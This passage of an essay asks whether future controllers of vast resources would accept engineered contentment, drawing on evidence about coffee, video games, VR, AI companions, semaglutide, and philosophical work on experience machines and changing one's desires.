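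Coffee is useful evidence because it has few of the drawbacks that keep people from stronger drugs. It is legal, cheap and fairly safe. Many people drink it every day, but largely to wake up and get on with something else. Ecstasy comes closer to the bliss that Cannon imagines, yet people who take it typically do so only a few times a year. It loses its effect with frequent use and can leave people miserable for days, so their restraint is weaker evidence than the coffee drinkers' habits.

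Judging by how many drug users already have a drug use disorder, perhaps a fifth would take far more of a perfect drug, and the growth in daily cannabis use suggests that this share could rise. But a controller could use a pleasure device every evening, as other people have a drink, and still pursue other ambitions during the day, such as building monuments.

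## Video games and virtual leisure as partial experience machines

Video games, virtual reality (VR) and AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner) give people new surroundings or new company, as Nozick's machine would, whereas a drug changes how people feel about the surroundings they already have. Millions of people choose these products every day, so their habits may show whether controllers would accept artificial experiences, depending on how closely the products resemble the machine.

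### How close they come to the machine

| | User knows it is artificial | User can leave at will | User really acts | User meets real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (1974) | Not while inside | Only between two-year spells | No, in Nozick's view | No |
| Single-player game | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the game | No |
| Online multiplayer game | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it affects others | Yes |
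| VR headset | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some applications |
| AI companion | Usually | Yes | Yes, in conversation | No |

The philosopher Stefano Gualeni (2016), in an essay also called *The Experience Machine*, finds a paradox in Nozick's story. Users must know about the machine to choose their next two years of experiences, but they must forget about it once they plug in, or everything inside would seem artificial. So the machine needs a way to suppress memories. Gualeni expects that without one, people would use the machine much like a games console, for limited periods, to relax, learn or talk to others. He admits that this is speculative, and that people who are depressed or grieving might want to stay longer.

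The popularity of games can show how much time people give to experiences they know are artificial. Nozick's machine would make people forget the world outside, which no game or headset does, so this popularity doesn't prove that they would enter it.

### How much time people spend

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on about 6,100 people's accounts of what they did on one day in 2025. Americans aged 15 or over spent an average of 37 minutes a day playing games or using a computer for leisure, up from 25 minutes in 2015. Both figures include board games and social media. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* reports an advertising trade body's analysis of the same survey, which found that games alone took 24 minutes a day.

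That is just under three hours a week, about as long as the average American drinker spends under the influence of alcohol. Television took 2.6 hours a day. The true figure for games may be higher, because interviewers recorded only each person's main activity and would have missed a phone game played while watching television. A government shutdown also left about six weeks of the autumn without data.

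Some groups play much more. People aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half a day on games and leisure computing. Among full-time workers, the lowest-paid quarter spent 39 minutes and the highest-paid quarter 22. The highest-paid had less leisure overall, but they also spent a smaller share of it on games and computers, about 10% compared with over 15% for the lowest-paid. Age may explain part of this difference, since young people tend to earn less. Still, there is no sign in these figures that people turn to virtual leisure as they become richer.

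Gaming is also concentrated among a few people. Marginal Revolution's *Labor Force Participation and Video Games* (2016) quotes the economist Erik Hurst, who found that young, lower-skilled American men without jobs played for an average of about two hours a day in 2014, and that about a tenth played for six. A controller would have as much free time as these men and many more ways to fill it.

### Have games drawn young men away from work?

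*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) examines whether better games made young men less willing to work. If so, an artificial pleasure would already have displaced some of people's other pursuits. The paper compares American men aged 21 to 30 in 2004–07 with those in the same age group in 2014–17. Weekly paid work fell from 38.4 to 36.6 hours, while recreational computing, which includes games, rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours a week.

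These changes don't show which caused which. Men who lost their jobs in the recession would have had more time to play even if games had stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, the economists used the idea of a leisure luxury, an activity that takes up a growing share of people's free time as they get more of it. If h is the time a person spends on an activity and H is all their leisure time, then

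β = (percentage change in h) / (percentage change in H)

and the activity is a leisure luxury if β is above one. Their estimate had four steps.

1. They sorted 6,780 young men into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period, and compared how the groups used their free time. They assumed that some groups had more free time because of the job market, and not because they liked games more. On this assumption, β was about 2.5 for recreational computing, 1.2 for television and films, 0.8 for sleeping, eating and personal care, and 0.5 for socialising.
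2. They assumed that sleep and personal care had not become more enjoyable. Time spent on these rose by 6.7%, so recreational computing should have risen by about 3.3 times as much, or 22%, if it had not improved either. It actually rose by 60%. (They measured growth in logarithms. In ordinary terms, a rise from 3.3 to 6.1 hours is about 85%.)
3. They attributed the other 38% to better games and computers, and calculated that this improvement made an extra hour of leisure 2.5% more valuable to young men.
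4. A 2.5% rise in the value of leisure discourages work as much as a 2.5% pay cut. Earlier research suggested that a 1% pay cut reduces hours by about 0.86%, so better games would have reduced them by about 2.2%.

That is roughly 50 minutes a week. Young men's hours fell by 4.5% and older men's by 1.5%, so games would account for nearly half of the young men's decline and nearly three quarters of the gap between the two groups' declines. With other plausible values for two of the parameters, the estimated reduction ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) gave a range of 1.5% to 3.0% in the working paper.

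Abraham and Kearney (2020), who reviewed explanations for falling employment in the United States, took the idea seriously but objected that the estimates depend on many assumptions nobody can check. Games improved everywhere at once, so the economists had no natural comparison group. Abraham and Kearney also asked why games would affect young men but not older ones, who could buy the same consoles. Perhaps it had become less shameful for a young man to be out of work and living with his parents. The share of jobless young men who lived with a parent or close relative rose from 46% in 2000–03 to 67% in 2012–15.

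The time-use data give some support to this alternative. *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, a preliminary draft by Kimbrough (2019), found that young men who lived with their parents had gone from playing games for about two hours a week to over six, while other young men still played for under three. Men who had left work within the past few months played for between 4.1 and 5.5 hours a week, compared with 3.0 for men with jobs, a difference small enough to be chance. Men who had been out of the labour force for longer played for 10.4 hours. If men had left their jobs because of games, one would expect them to start playing heavily straight away. But few men in the survey had just left work, and some of those who had were probably busy looking for another job.

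Kimbrough also found that young men had cut their television time by more than they had increased their gaming, which suggests that games mainly replaced television. Aguiar and colleagues countered that on days with major televised sport, people watched about 11 minutes more television but spent no less time on computers. Television and computer use therefore don't seem to be close substitutes, at least from day to day.

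Two press critics doubted that jobless men were idling. Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* points out that young men without jobs played games 2.5 hours a week more than before, but cut their total leisure by 4.8 hours and spent 4.7 more hours on education and looking for work. The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017* notes that young American men went back to work as the job market improved, even though games had not become worse. In Japan, where games are presumably also common, employment among young men had risen slightly.

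Games may have had some effect on young men's work, but probably a small one. Even the published estimate leaves these men working over 36 hours a week. A man who no longer had to work would presumably play more. If he turned all 36.6 hours of work into leisure, he would have 100 hours of leisure instead of 63.4, and a β of 2.48 would multiply his recreational computing by

(100/63.4)^2.48 ≈ 3.1

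which comes to about 19 hours a week. The jobless young men in the data actually spent 12. Either way, at least four fifths of his free time would go to other things.

### Do games make people more content?

Time spent playing is weak evidence of contentment, because people can spend hours on something that does them no good, as Portenoy's patient did. Surveys that compare players with non-players are also weak evidence, because unhappy people may turn to games for comfort.

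Egami and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*. Consoles were so scarce in Japan during the pandemic that shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. Shops drew the winners at random, so the researchers could compare them with entrants who lost but had wanted a console just as much. They surveyed 97,602 people, of whom about 8,000 had entered a lottery.

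Owning a Nintendo Switch improved mental health scores on a psychological distress questionnaire by about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 73rd percentile. The PlayStation 5 reduced distress by only about 0.1 standard deviations and raised life satisfaction by about 0.2. Playing more also helped, but the extra benefit shrank beyond about three hours a day.

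The pandemic probably enlarged these effects, since people were stuck at home and a console was one of the few ways to have fun with friends. The results also apply only to people who wanted a console enough to enter a lottery. Vuorre and colleagues (2022) followed nearly 39,000 adults who already played one of seven popular games and found that playing time had almost no effect on well-being. Using playing times supplied by the publishers, they estimated that an average player would need to play ten more hours a day to notice any change. The two results are compatible if a person's first console makes much more difference than another hour on one they already own.

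Both results suggest that the benefits of games level off quickly, which gives some support to the hope that contentment takes few resources. But the Japanese winners were only somewhat less distressed and somewhat more satisfied, and nobody reported that they had stopped wanting other things.

### Are virtual achievements real?

Nozick thought that people in his machine only seem to do things. In 2000 he wrote that the contents of a virtual reality would similarly not be truly real, even if everyone were plugged into the same one. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual objects are digital objects, made of data in a computer, and that they have effects. A virtual sword changes what happens to other virtual objects, and it may change how two players feel about each other. He considers virtual objects real because they exist and have effects outside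 our minds, although they may not be what they look like, as a virtual kitten is not a real kitten.

Some virtual activities and relationships, however, are also real ones. A conversation in VR is a real conversation, a friend met only in a game can be a real friend, and chess on a screen is still chess. The same isn't true of meals or mountains. A woman who wants to climb Everest hasn't done so if she climbs a simulated one, though she may have done something difficult.

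Chalmers also thinks Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine have much less force against ordinary virtual worlds. The machine's experiences are programmed in advance, but a player chooses what to do and can fail. Players can also show what sort of people they are, for example by helping a beginner or cheating a teammate. Virtual worlds are made by people, but so are cities, and few people think city life is unreal for that reason.

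One could accept all this and still think Nozick was right about his machine, because its users don't choose what happens or meet anybody. The disagreement is sharpest over a virtual world that offers real choices but no other people. For a forecast, though, who is right about the word "real" matters less than which desires a virtual world would satisfy, and each controller will judge that for herself.

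### Meeting desires about the world in a small part of it

A multiplayer game might satisfy a world-directed desire, which a perfect illusion would not. Suppose the galaxy owner wants to be the best player of a difficult game. If she practises for years and beats everyone who enters the championship, her skill and rank are facts about the world. If she later learned that her opponents had been programs designed to lose, she would feel cheated, because she had wanted to beat real people.

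EVE Online, a game in which alliances of players fight over thousands of imaginary star systems, shows how much of a ruler's ambition people can pursue in a virtual world. In January 2014, more than 7,000 players fought a battle that began after an alliance missed a payment and lost its claim to a system. Over about 21 hours, they destroyed ships worth roughly $300,000 when converted from the game's currency. The winners had really outmanoeuvred thousands of people and destroyed months of their work, though no one was hurt.

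This way of satisfying self-interest takes few resources and doesn't depend on premise 3, because the players want more than pleasant feelings. It depends instead on the premise that controllers could get what they want from the world in a very small part of it. A million opponents and their computers would need little more power than a million admirers, which the galaxy owner would hardly notice. Willing opponents may also be easier to find than sincere admirers, because opponents enjoy the game too. A would-be conqueror could fight enemies who had agreed to the war, which is much better than keeping a few planets of real victims, though a controller who wanted unwilling victims would find the game pointless.

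Rank is scarcer than friendship or skill, since each championship has only one winner. People partly avoid this problem by playing different games, so that one is the best local chess player and another is the fastest on a particular racing circuit. This works only if they don't all want the same prize. The galaxy owner may want the rank that her rivals respect most, and that may come from owning galaxies rather than from winning games.

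If the rivals came to care most about a game, they might use their galaxies to win it, by training thousands of coaches or building enormous computers to work out strategy. As with rival monuments, they would need a limit they could enforce. Formula One, where rich teams used to outspend each other, has capped each team's spending on its cars since 2021.

### Headsets, quitters and expensive knives

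Sales of VR headsets have been disappointing, even though headsets surround the user more completely than a screen does. This suggests that people don't want to lose themselves in another world. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide shipments fell by 12% in 2024 and by another 14%, year on year, in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 Meta, which sells most of the world's headsets, laid off about a tenth of the staff in the division that makes them and closed several of its VR game studios.

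Poor headset sales don't prove that people dislike immersion, because headsets are still heavy, make some people sick, and have few good games. But people evidently don't need immersion to spend time in virtual worlds. Roblox, where users build and visit such worlds mostly on phones and ordinary computers, reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. They may come for the games and their friends more than for any illusion of being somewhere else.

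Players also leave virtual worlds. The online game World of Warcraft had 10 million subscribers by 2010, according to Aguiar and colleagues. Its publisher reported 5.5 million in 2015 and then stopped releasing the number. Some of those who left will have moved to other games, so the decline is better evidence that people tire of one virtual world than that they tire of all of them. Even people who play compulsively often don't do so for long. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama (2017) surveyed 5,777 American adults twice, six months apart, and none of those who met the proposed criteria for gaming disorder in the first survey met them in the second. Few people met the criteria at all, so a larger sample could give a different result. Still, a controller who gave up her galaxy for a game might want it back a year later, and she would presumably have kept the right to reclaim it.

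Players pay large sums for virtual items that companies keep rare, even though the companies could make unlimited copies. In the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, people trade decorative knives and gloves that give no advantage in play. In October 2025 the game's owner, Valve, let players exchange five less prized items for a knife or a pair of gloves. Price-tracking sites estimated that the whole market, previously worth about $6 billion, lost around $2 billion in a couple of days. The knives looked the same as before, so much of their price had depended on other people not having one.

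This counts against the idea that virtual plenty would make people content, because players who could have free copies of everything would still compete for whatever was rare. But it does little to weaken the hope for a surplus, since buying a rare knife, like buying the Vermeer, only moves wealth to another owner. Players did not choose this scarcity, which earns Valve money, and a controller who owned the game could end it or keep it.

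### Affection from something that cannot be a friend

AI companions are a test of whether people will accept affection they know is simulated. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises parents about technology, 72% of about 1,060 American teenagers had used an AI companion, and about half used one regularly. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, but 80% of users spent more time with their friends than with the AI.

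In a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults by researchers at Brigham Young University, also published in 2025, 19% had chatted with an AI system designed to act as a romantic partner. About a fifth of these users, or roughly 4% of the whole sample, said they preferred talking to AI to talking to a real person. Some of them may have preferred it only because they found real people frightening or hard to meet.

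The surveys can't separate the effect of knowing a companion is artificial from the effect of its poor conversation, but experiments can, by changing only whether a reply is labelled as human or AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. AI had written the replies, but some people believed a human had. Compared with people who knew the truth, they rated the same kinds of reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most when a reply expressed shared feeling or care, and less when it only showed understanding. When people could choose who replied, they consistently preferred a human for emotional support.

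In a related experiment, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more "heard" than replies written by people, but that telling them AI had written a reply reduced the effect. People can therefore get partly real comfort from a reply with no real affection behind it. They seem to want a sympathetic friend both to make them feel understood, which is an experience, and to care about them, which is a fact about the friend. An AI companion can provide the feeling, but people who believe it feels nothing won't think it cares.

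Knowing this doesn't stop people from becoming attached. Users of the companion app Replika knew they were talking to software, but when the app removed erotic conversation in 2023, many said that their companion's personality had changed and that they were grieving for it. Such attachment may grow with use, as it did with the children's blankets, and a label that put someone off at first might hardly matter after ten years.

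Controllers also have a special reason to consider artificial friends. Anyone who is kind to the owner of a galaxy may be hoping she will give them a star, so she has reason to doubt her human friends' affection too. She might trust an artificial companion that wanted nothing from her, if she could be sure its makers wanted nothing either. Future AI systems might also really care about her. Nobody knows whether a machine can have such feelings, but if she were convinced that one did, she would no longer see its affection as simulated, and it could satisfy her desire for love without requiring a galaxy.

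## Changing what people want instead of giving it to them

Games, headsets and AI companions offer people new ways to get what they already want. An engineer could instead change the person. If the galaxy owner wants to cover her planets with monuments, the engineer might make her happier while she builds them, weaken her wish to build them, or give her the feeling that she has already done something just as great. People might call any of these changes contentment, but each would have a very different effect on how much of the galaxy she used.

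### Raising mood

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology should abolish suffering, but not by wireheading. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on his website, HedWeb, he proposes "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even their worst feelings would be pleasant. A wirehead at maximum pleasure would feel no different if her house caught fire, whereas a person in Pearce's future would feel less blissful and so would still leave. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's profile of him, Pearce considers the plan compatible with many different values and goals.

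Those goals could include owning a galaxy. Let u(c) be how happy the galaxy owner is when she spends c on herself. If the engineer raises her mood by a fixed amount h, one more unit of spending adds

[u(c + 1) + h] − [u(c) + h] = u(c + 1) − u(c)

which is what it added before. She has as much reason as ever to build another monument, even if she builds only for pleasure. A wirehead at the maximum has nothing to gain from one. Pearce wants to end suffering, not to free galaxies, so this is no criticism of his plan. But the sensitivity that would keep people functioning would also keep them ambitious.

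The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, suggests that an unusually good mood can last for decades. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her without naming her. At 66 she needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that most people find very painful. All her life she had had cuts and burns that didn't hurt, and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. She was happy and optimistic, scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also often forgot words and mislaid her keys.

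Cameron lacks a small piece of DNA in a region called FAAH-OUT. She also has a common variant of the neighbouring gene FAAH, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people. Drugs that block the enzyme have failed in trials, so engineers can't simply copy this effect with a drug. A later study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), found that several other genes were also unusually active or inactive in her cells, so anandamide may not be the whole explanation.

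She is only one person, she lacks some of the warning signals that Pearce wants to keep, and nobody measured her ambitions. But she had the operation because her thumb had become deformed and harder to use, even though it didn't hurt, so her good mood evidently hadn't stopped her wanting a working hand.

A cheerful person may still want an empire. People with hypomania, a milder form of mania, often feel wonderful and start more projects than they can finish. Raising mood would reduce demand mainly among controllers who want things in order to escape feeling bad, such as a man who builds palaces because he feels worthless without them. Like the pleasure pill, raising mood would probably be easier to accept than a more drastic change but free fewer resources.

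### Weakening a want

Weakening a want could free far more, if it is the right one. In the earlier model of a selfish desire that never saturates, a controller kept a billion units for herself because each was worth 0.0011 to her when she spent it on herself and 0.001 when it went to other ends. A drug that weakened her selfish desire by 10% would reduce the first value to 0.00099, which is below 0.001, so she would give everything away. A drug that weakened all her wants equally would not change her choice. If it weakened them all by 10%, the value of other ends would also fall, to 0.0009, and she would still keep everything.

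The best evidence that a drug can weaken particular wants comes from semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy for diabetes and weight loss. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite, and some people who took it also lost interest in alcohol.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people with alcohol use disorder who weren't trying to drink less. Over nine weeks, those on semaglutide came to crave alcohol less than those on the placebo and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days. In a laboratory session, the researchers offered people their favourite drink and paid them to put off starting. Semaglutide didn't make them wait longer, but among those who drank, the semaglutide group drank less than the placebo group. Only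 25 people provided complete data for this comparison.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with a higher dose, reported in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. Their 108 patients in Copenhagen all had obesity, wanted treatment for their drinking, and received therapy during the trial. At the start, they drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. After 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days had fallen by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and 26 with the placebo. After adjusting for differences at the start, semaglutide prevented about four heavy drinking days a month. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo, so about two thirds of that improvement also happened without the drug. Many patients could probably guess which treatment they were getting, since 57% of those on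 semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7% of those on the placebo.

Other studies also show moderate effects. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2026 trial of semaglutide tablets. The trial missed its main target, which was to reduce craving triggered by reminders of alcohol in a laboratory, but the tablets did reduce heavy drinking days. *About half of drinkers on GLP-1s say they imbibed less* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) describes a survey in which 44% of people who drank while taking a GLP-1 drug said they drank less, and most of the rest reported no change.

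The effect may extend beyond alcohol. A study of more than 600,000 American veterans with diabetes found that those on GLP-1 drugs were about 15% to 20% less likely to develop problems with most of the substances it covered, according to NPR's *GLP-1s have transformed weight loss and diabetes. Is addiction next?* (2026). In absolute terms, about seven fewer people per thousand developed a substance use disorder over three years (Tirrell, *Could popular weight loss drugs become the new treatment for addiction?*, 2026). Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Evidence on smoking is mixed. Among Hendershot's 13 smokers, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on the placebo, but Klausen found no such difference among 31 smokers.

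*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) compares these drugs to a brake on escalation. Someone hoping for a surplus would want a similar effect. If a drug acted on ambition as semaglutide seems to act on drinking, the galaxy owner might still start monuments but be satisfied with fewer. No known drug does this. Unlike hunger and the urge to drink, which are bodily appetites, a wish for lasting fame depends on beliefs about history and other people.

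Weakening a want doesn't have to make life less pleasant. *Quieting "Food Noise"*, a review of research on appetite, describes an experiment in which people with obesity received chocolate milk inside a brain scanner. A GLP-1 drug reduced activity in their reward regions when a light signalled that the milk was coming, but brought their weak response to the taste closer to normal. This suggests that the drug reduced wanting without reducing liking, though another review, *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy*, finds that effects on wanting vary between studies. Semaglutide weakened a troublesome want in Klausen's patients, but they reported only slightly better psychological health and no better quality of life overall.

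No trial has shown that the reduction in drinking lasts after people stop taking the drug. BioSpace's *Altimmune gears up for FDA meeting on pivotal Phase 3 trial* reports that two year-long trials of a related drug, with 1,100 patients planned for each, should finish in early 2028. If a drug suppressed an ambition only while a person was taking it, she would need to keep choosing to take the drug.

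### Adding a sense of meaning

Some controllers may want monuments because they want their lives to matter. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life a point in a "solved world", where machines do all the work and human nature is fully malleable. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia* (2024), Scott Alexander treats safe wireheading as the worst case, since anyone who found nothing better to do could live in perfect bliss. If that bliss seemed meaningless, engineers could also make people find deep significance in a grain of sand, which Alexander calls "wireheaded-meaning".

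Drugs can already produce a feeling of meaning for a few hours. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 36 healthy volunteers. Two months later, about two thirds rated the experience among the five most meaningful of their lives. People can also have this feeling about nonsense. William James wrote pages of insights that seemed profound while he was breathing nitrous oxide, but found them to be drivel when he was sober.

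Whether this would reduce a controller's demand depends on what seemed meaningful to her. If she found a grain of sand meaningful, she might lose interest in monuments. But if the engineer made everything seem more meaningful, her monuments would seem so too, and she might build them zealously. A feeling of achievement also tends to fade as people set themselves the next goal, so the engineered feeling would have to last or return whenever she wanted it.

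Many people would regard such feelings as cheating. Alexander describes the alternatives Bostrom offers them, each for people with a stricter idea of cheating than the last. They could study great art with enhanced minds, enjoy endless cups of tea, or climb Everest without help from machines. Someone who needed to make a difference to another person could climb it for a friend who had arranged to be sad unless she did. Alexander finds this gimmicky. For people who want a purpose that nobody invented for their benefit, he thinks the book's best offer is religious ritual or something like it, such as honouring a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. All of these would take very few resources.

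In another review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could no longer do if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Bostrom also suggests that pleasure might make up for lost meaning, but Hammerton objects that he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Each controller would have to weigh them for herself, and some would want to have achieved something real.

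A controller also differs from most people in this solved world because her decisions still matter. Even if machines give better advice than she could, she decides what happens to the galaxy. Alexander notes that Bostrom barely discusses politics as a source of meaning. If deciding is one of the few important things left for a person to do, she may want to keep deciding even after she has stopped wanting anything for herself.

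### Why people might refuse to lose a want

The main objection to changing wants is that people's present wants stand in the way:

1. People judge a change to their wants by the wants they have when they decide.
2. Removing a want doesn't fulfil it, and usually ends any effort to fulfil it.
3. So by the standard of that want, removing it is worse than keeping it.
4. So people will refuse to have it removed.

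Step 3 does not follow for every desire. Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A woman who wants a swim after dinner wants it only if she still feels like swimming by then, so she loses nothing if the desire disappears before then. A mother's desire for her son to recover from an illness is unconditional, since she would be horrified to learn that she would stop caring tomorrow. Desires for luxuries are often conditional, like the desire for a swim. The galaxy owner might not mind losing her taste for a larger palace, but her wish to be remembered may not depend on whether she still has it next year.

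Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because a person has other desires besides the one under threat. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that people also have second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. A pill that removed the craving would frustrate it but fulfil his second-order desire. He sides with the second-order desire, so he has good reason to take the pill.

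People already accept, and sometimes seek, the removal of desires they dislike. Klausen's patients had asked for help with their drinking, so most of them presumably wished they didn't want to drink, like the unwilling addict. Five patients on the placebo left the trial because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide, though they may have wanted it mainly to lose weight.

If the galaxy owner were proud of her ambition, it would be much harder to persuade her to take a pill that removed it. She would want the monuments and also want to be the sort of person who wants them, so both desires would give her a reason to refuse. If her ambition faded by itself, she might even try to restore it. Frankfurt thought that a willing addict, who is glad of his addiction, would try to restore his craving if it weakened.

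The objection is therefore strong for wants that people endorse and weak for those they would rather not have. Some of the wants that use the most resources may be unwelcome. Few people enjoy envy, so the galaxy owner might gladly take a pill that stopped her minding that a rival's monument was taller, even if she would never agree to stop loving architecture. If envy was her only reason for adding another thousand metres to her own monument, the pill would save all the resources the extra height would have used. A controller who kept building defences because she couldn't stop worrying might also want to worry less, but she might think that worrying had kept her alive.

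### Choices that people cannot judge beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. But becoming vampires may have changed what they find wonderful. Paul argues that people can't judge such a choice by imagining how it would feel, because they don't know what it is like or what they will care about afterwards. She thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what their new life would be like and who they would become.

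If Paul is right, a controller who refuses because she expects a life without ambition to feel empty may have no good basis for that expectation, but the same argument also undermines confident acceptance. She may also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how the change would feel, just as a father can want to keep loving his daughter without knowing what indifference is like. People who can't judge a change often stay as they are, so Paul's argument may make refusals less justified without making them less common.

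Bostrom suggests that people dismiss extreme bliss partly because they know only poor imitations of it. According to Alexander, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss wireheading for reminding them of drugs and pornography, since a good version would be neither tawdry nor shallow. In Bostrom's earlier "Letter from Utopia" (2008), a blissful inhabitant of the future wishes he could share one second of his experience with the reader, evidently expecting this to win the reader over.

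A taste of bliss might change someone's mind by giving her evidence or by giving her a new craving. A man who tries an oyster may learn that he likes oysters, but a man who tries cigarettes may come to want them without enjoying them much. The galaxy owner could partly tell these effects apart by trying bliss for an hour, then returning to ordinary life for a year before deciding. If she still valued the experience then, her desire would be more than a passing craving, but she might still not choose bliss permanently. Many people who value psychedelic experiences don't want one every day, and most of the soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam did not go back to regular use at home.

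A controller might also refuse a taste because she expected it to convert her. She would have good reason to refuse if she feared it would give her a craving that served someone else's plans for her galaxy, but no reason if it would change her mind only by teaching her something true.

### Small steps

Someone who would refuse to give up an ambition all at once might still lose it gradually. Suppose that every year the galaxy owner has a treatment that helps her sleep but weakens her ambition by 5%. She hardly notices a 5% loss, and each year she judges the next treatment by whatever ambition she has left. After sixty years she has

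0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

or less than 5% of her original ambition. If the engineer had proposed that at the start, she would have thrown him out. The controller in the earlier model would change much sooner, since two such treatments would reduce the worth of a unit spent on herself from 0.0011 to about 0.00099, slightly less than it was worth to her elsewhere.

People's wants already change like this on their own. Many sixty-year-olds no longer want what they wanted at twenty, and few see this as a disaster. People also accept treatments that weaken wants they weren't trying to change. Hendershot's participants had no plans to drink less, and the veterans were taking a diabetes drug.

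A controller who compared herself each year with a record of what she had wanted at the start would notice gradual changes. She could also decide in advance which wants she was willing to lose and have advisers stop any treatment that affected the others. Gradual change can also expand what people want. For example, a ruler who wanted only a secure border has a new border to secure after each conquest.

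### Is altered satisfaction good for the person?

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls such preferences adaptive. People come to want less because they can't get more, usually without noticing. Elster doubts that satisfying these preferences makes people better off, because the preferences are not really their own. He is less troubled by people deliberately shaping their own character, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do.

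His criticism doesn't apply well to a controller who could have anything she wants and chooses a calmer life. It applies better to the yearly treatments because they changed her ambition without her noticing, although the change wasn't a response to anything being out of reach.

Amartya Sen argues that someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so her satisfaction is a bad guide to how well she is doing. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were probably no healthier. Sen's argument would apply directly if controllers kept nearly everything and altered everybody else to be content with almost nothing.

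It is harder to say what is good for someone who is already doing well. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he loves his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace these attachments with simpler, more easily satisfied tastes, such as watching television. Suppose he would be happy without the pill but even happier with it.

If more happiness or satisfaction is always better for a person, he should take a pill that replaces his desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. John Rawls objected to theories that would make us "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction. The old and new desires may also be too different to compare, in which case, Arneson writes, we should be neither glad nor sad if a friend swallowed the pill by accident.

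Philosophers who hold a preference-affecting view think it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy those. On this view, the pill would be bad for Arneson because it would frustrate his present attachments, and the pleasures of watching television couldn't make up for that. One can object that this gives present wants too much weight. A teenager who cares only about his band may be lucky if he later comes to care about other things, even if the band breaks up. But he develops his new interests through his own experience, whereas the pill would replace all of Arneson's at once.

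A controller who held this view would not accept new wants just because the engineer promised she would be delighted with them. But she could still accept some of his offers. If she already wished to be less envious, losing her envy would satisfy a preference she had before he made the offer.

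## What contented controllers would do with power and surplus

Suppose the galaxy owner has accepted the device, feels wonderful and wants nothing more for herself. The fifth premise of the cheap-contentment argument is that she would let her surplus go to other ends. She can do that only if she still owns the galaxy. Even if she does, she might keep it to protect her bliss, or have no other end in mind.

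### Who stays in control

Controllers who accept engineered bliss may stop competing with those who refuse it, and they can lose their influence without anyone attacking them. Suppose that 100 controllers start with equal holdings and 25 accept. Those 25 keep the stars they have, while the other 75 go on settling new ones and their holdings grow by 1% a year. After 500 years, the holdings of the 75 are about 145 times larger, and the share owned by the 25 has fallen from 25% to 0.2%. Those who refused then decide what happens to almost everything.

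This kind of growth has to stop once every reachable star has an owner, so a controller who accepts late gives up less influence than one who accepts early. Forethought also points out that such slow selection matters little if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last.

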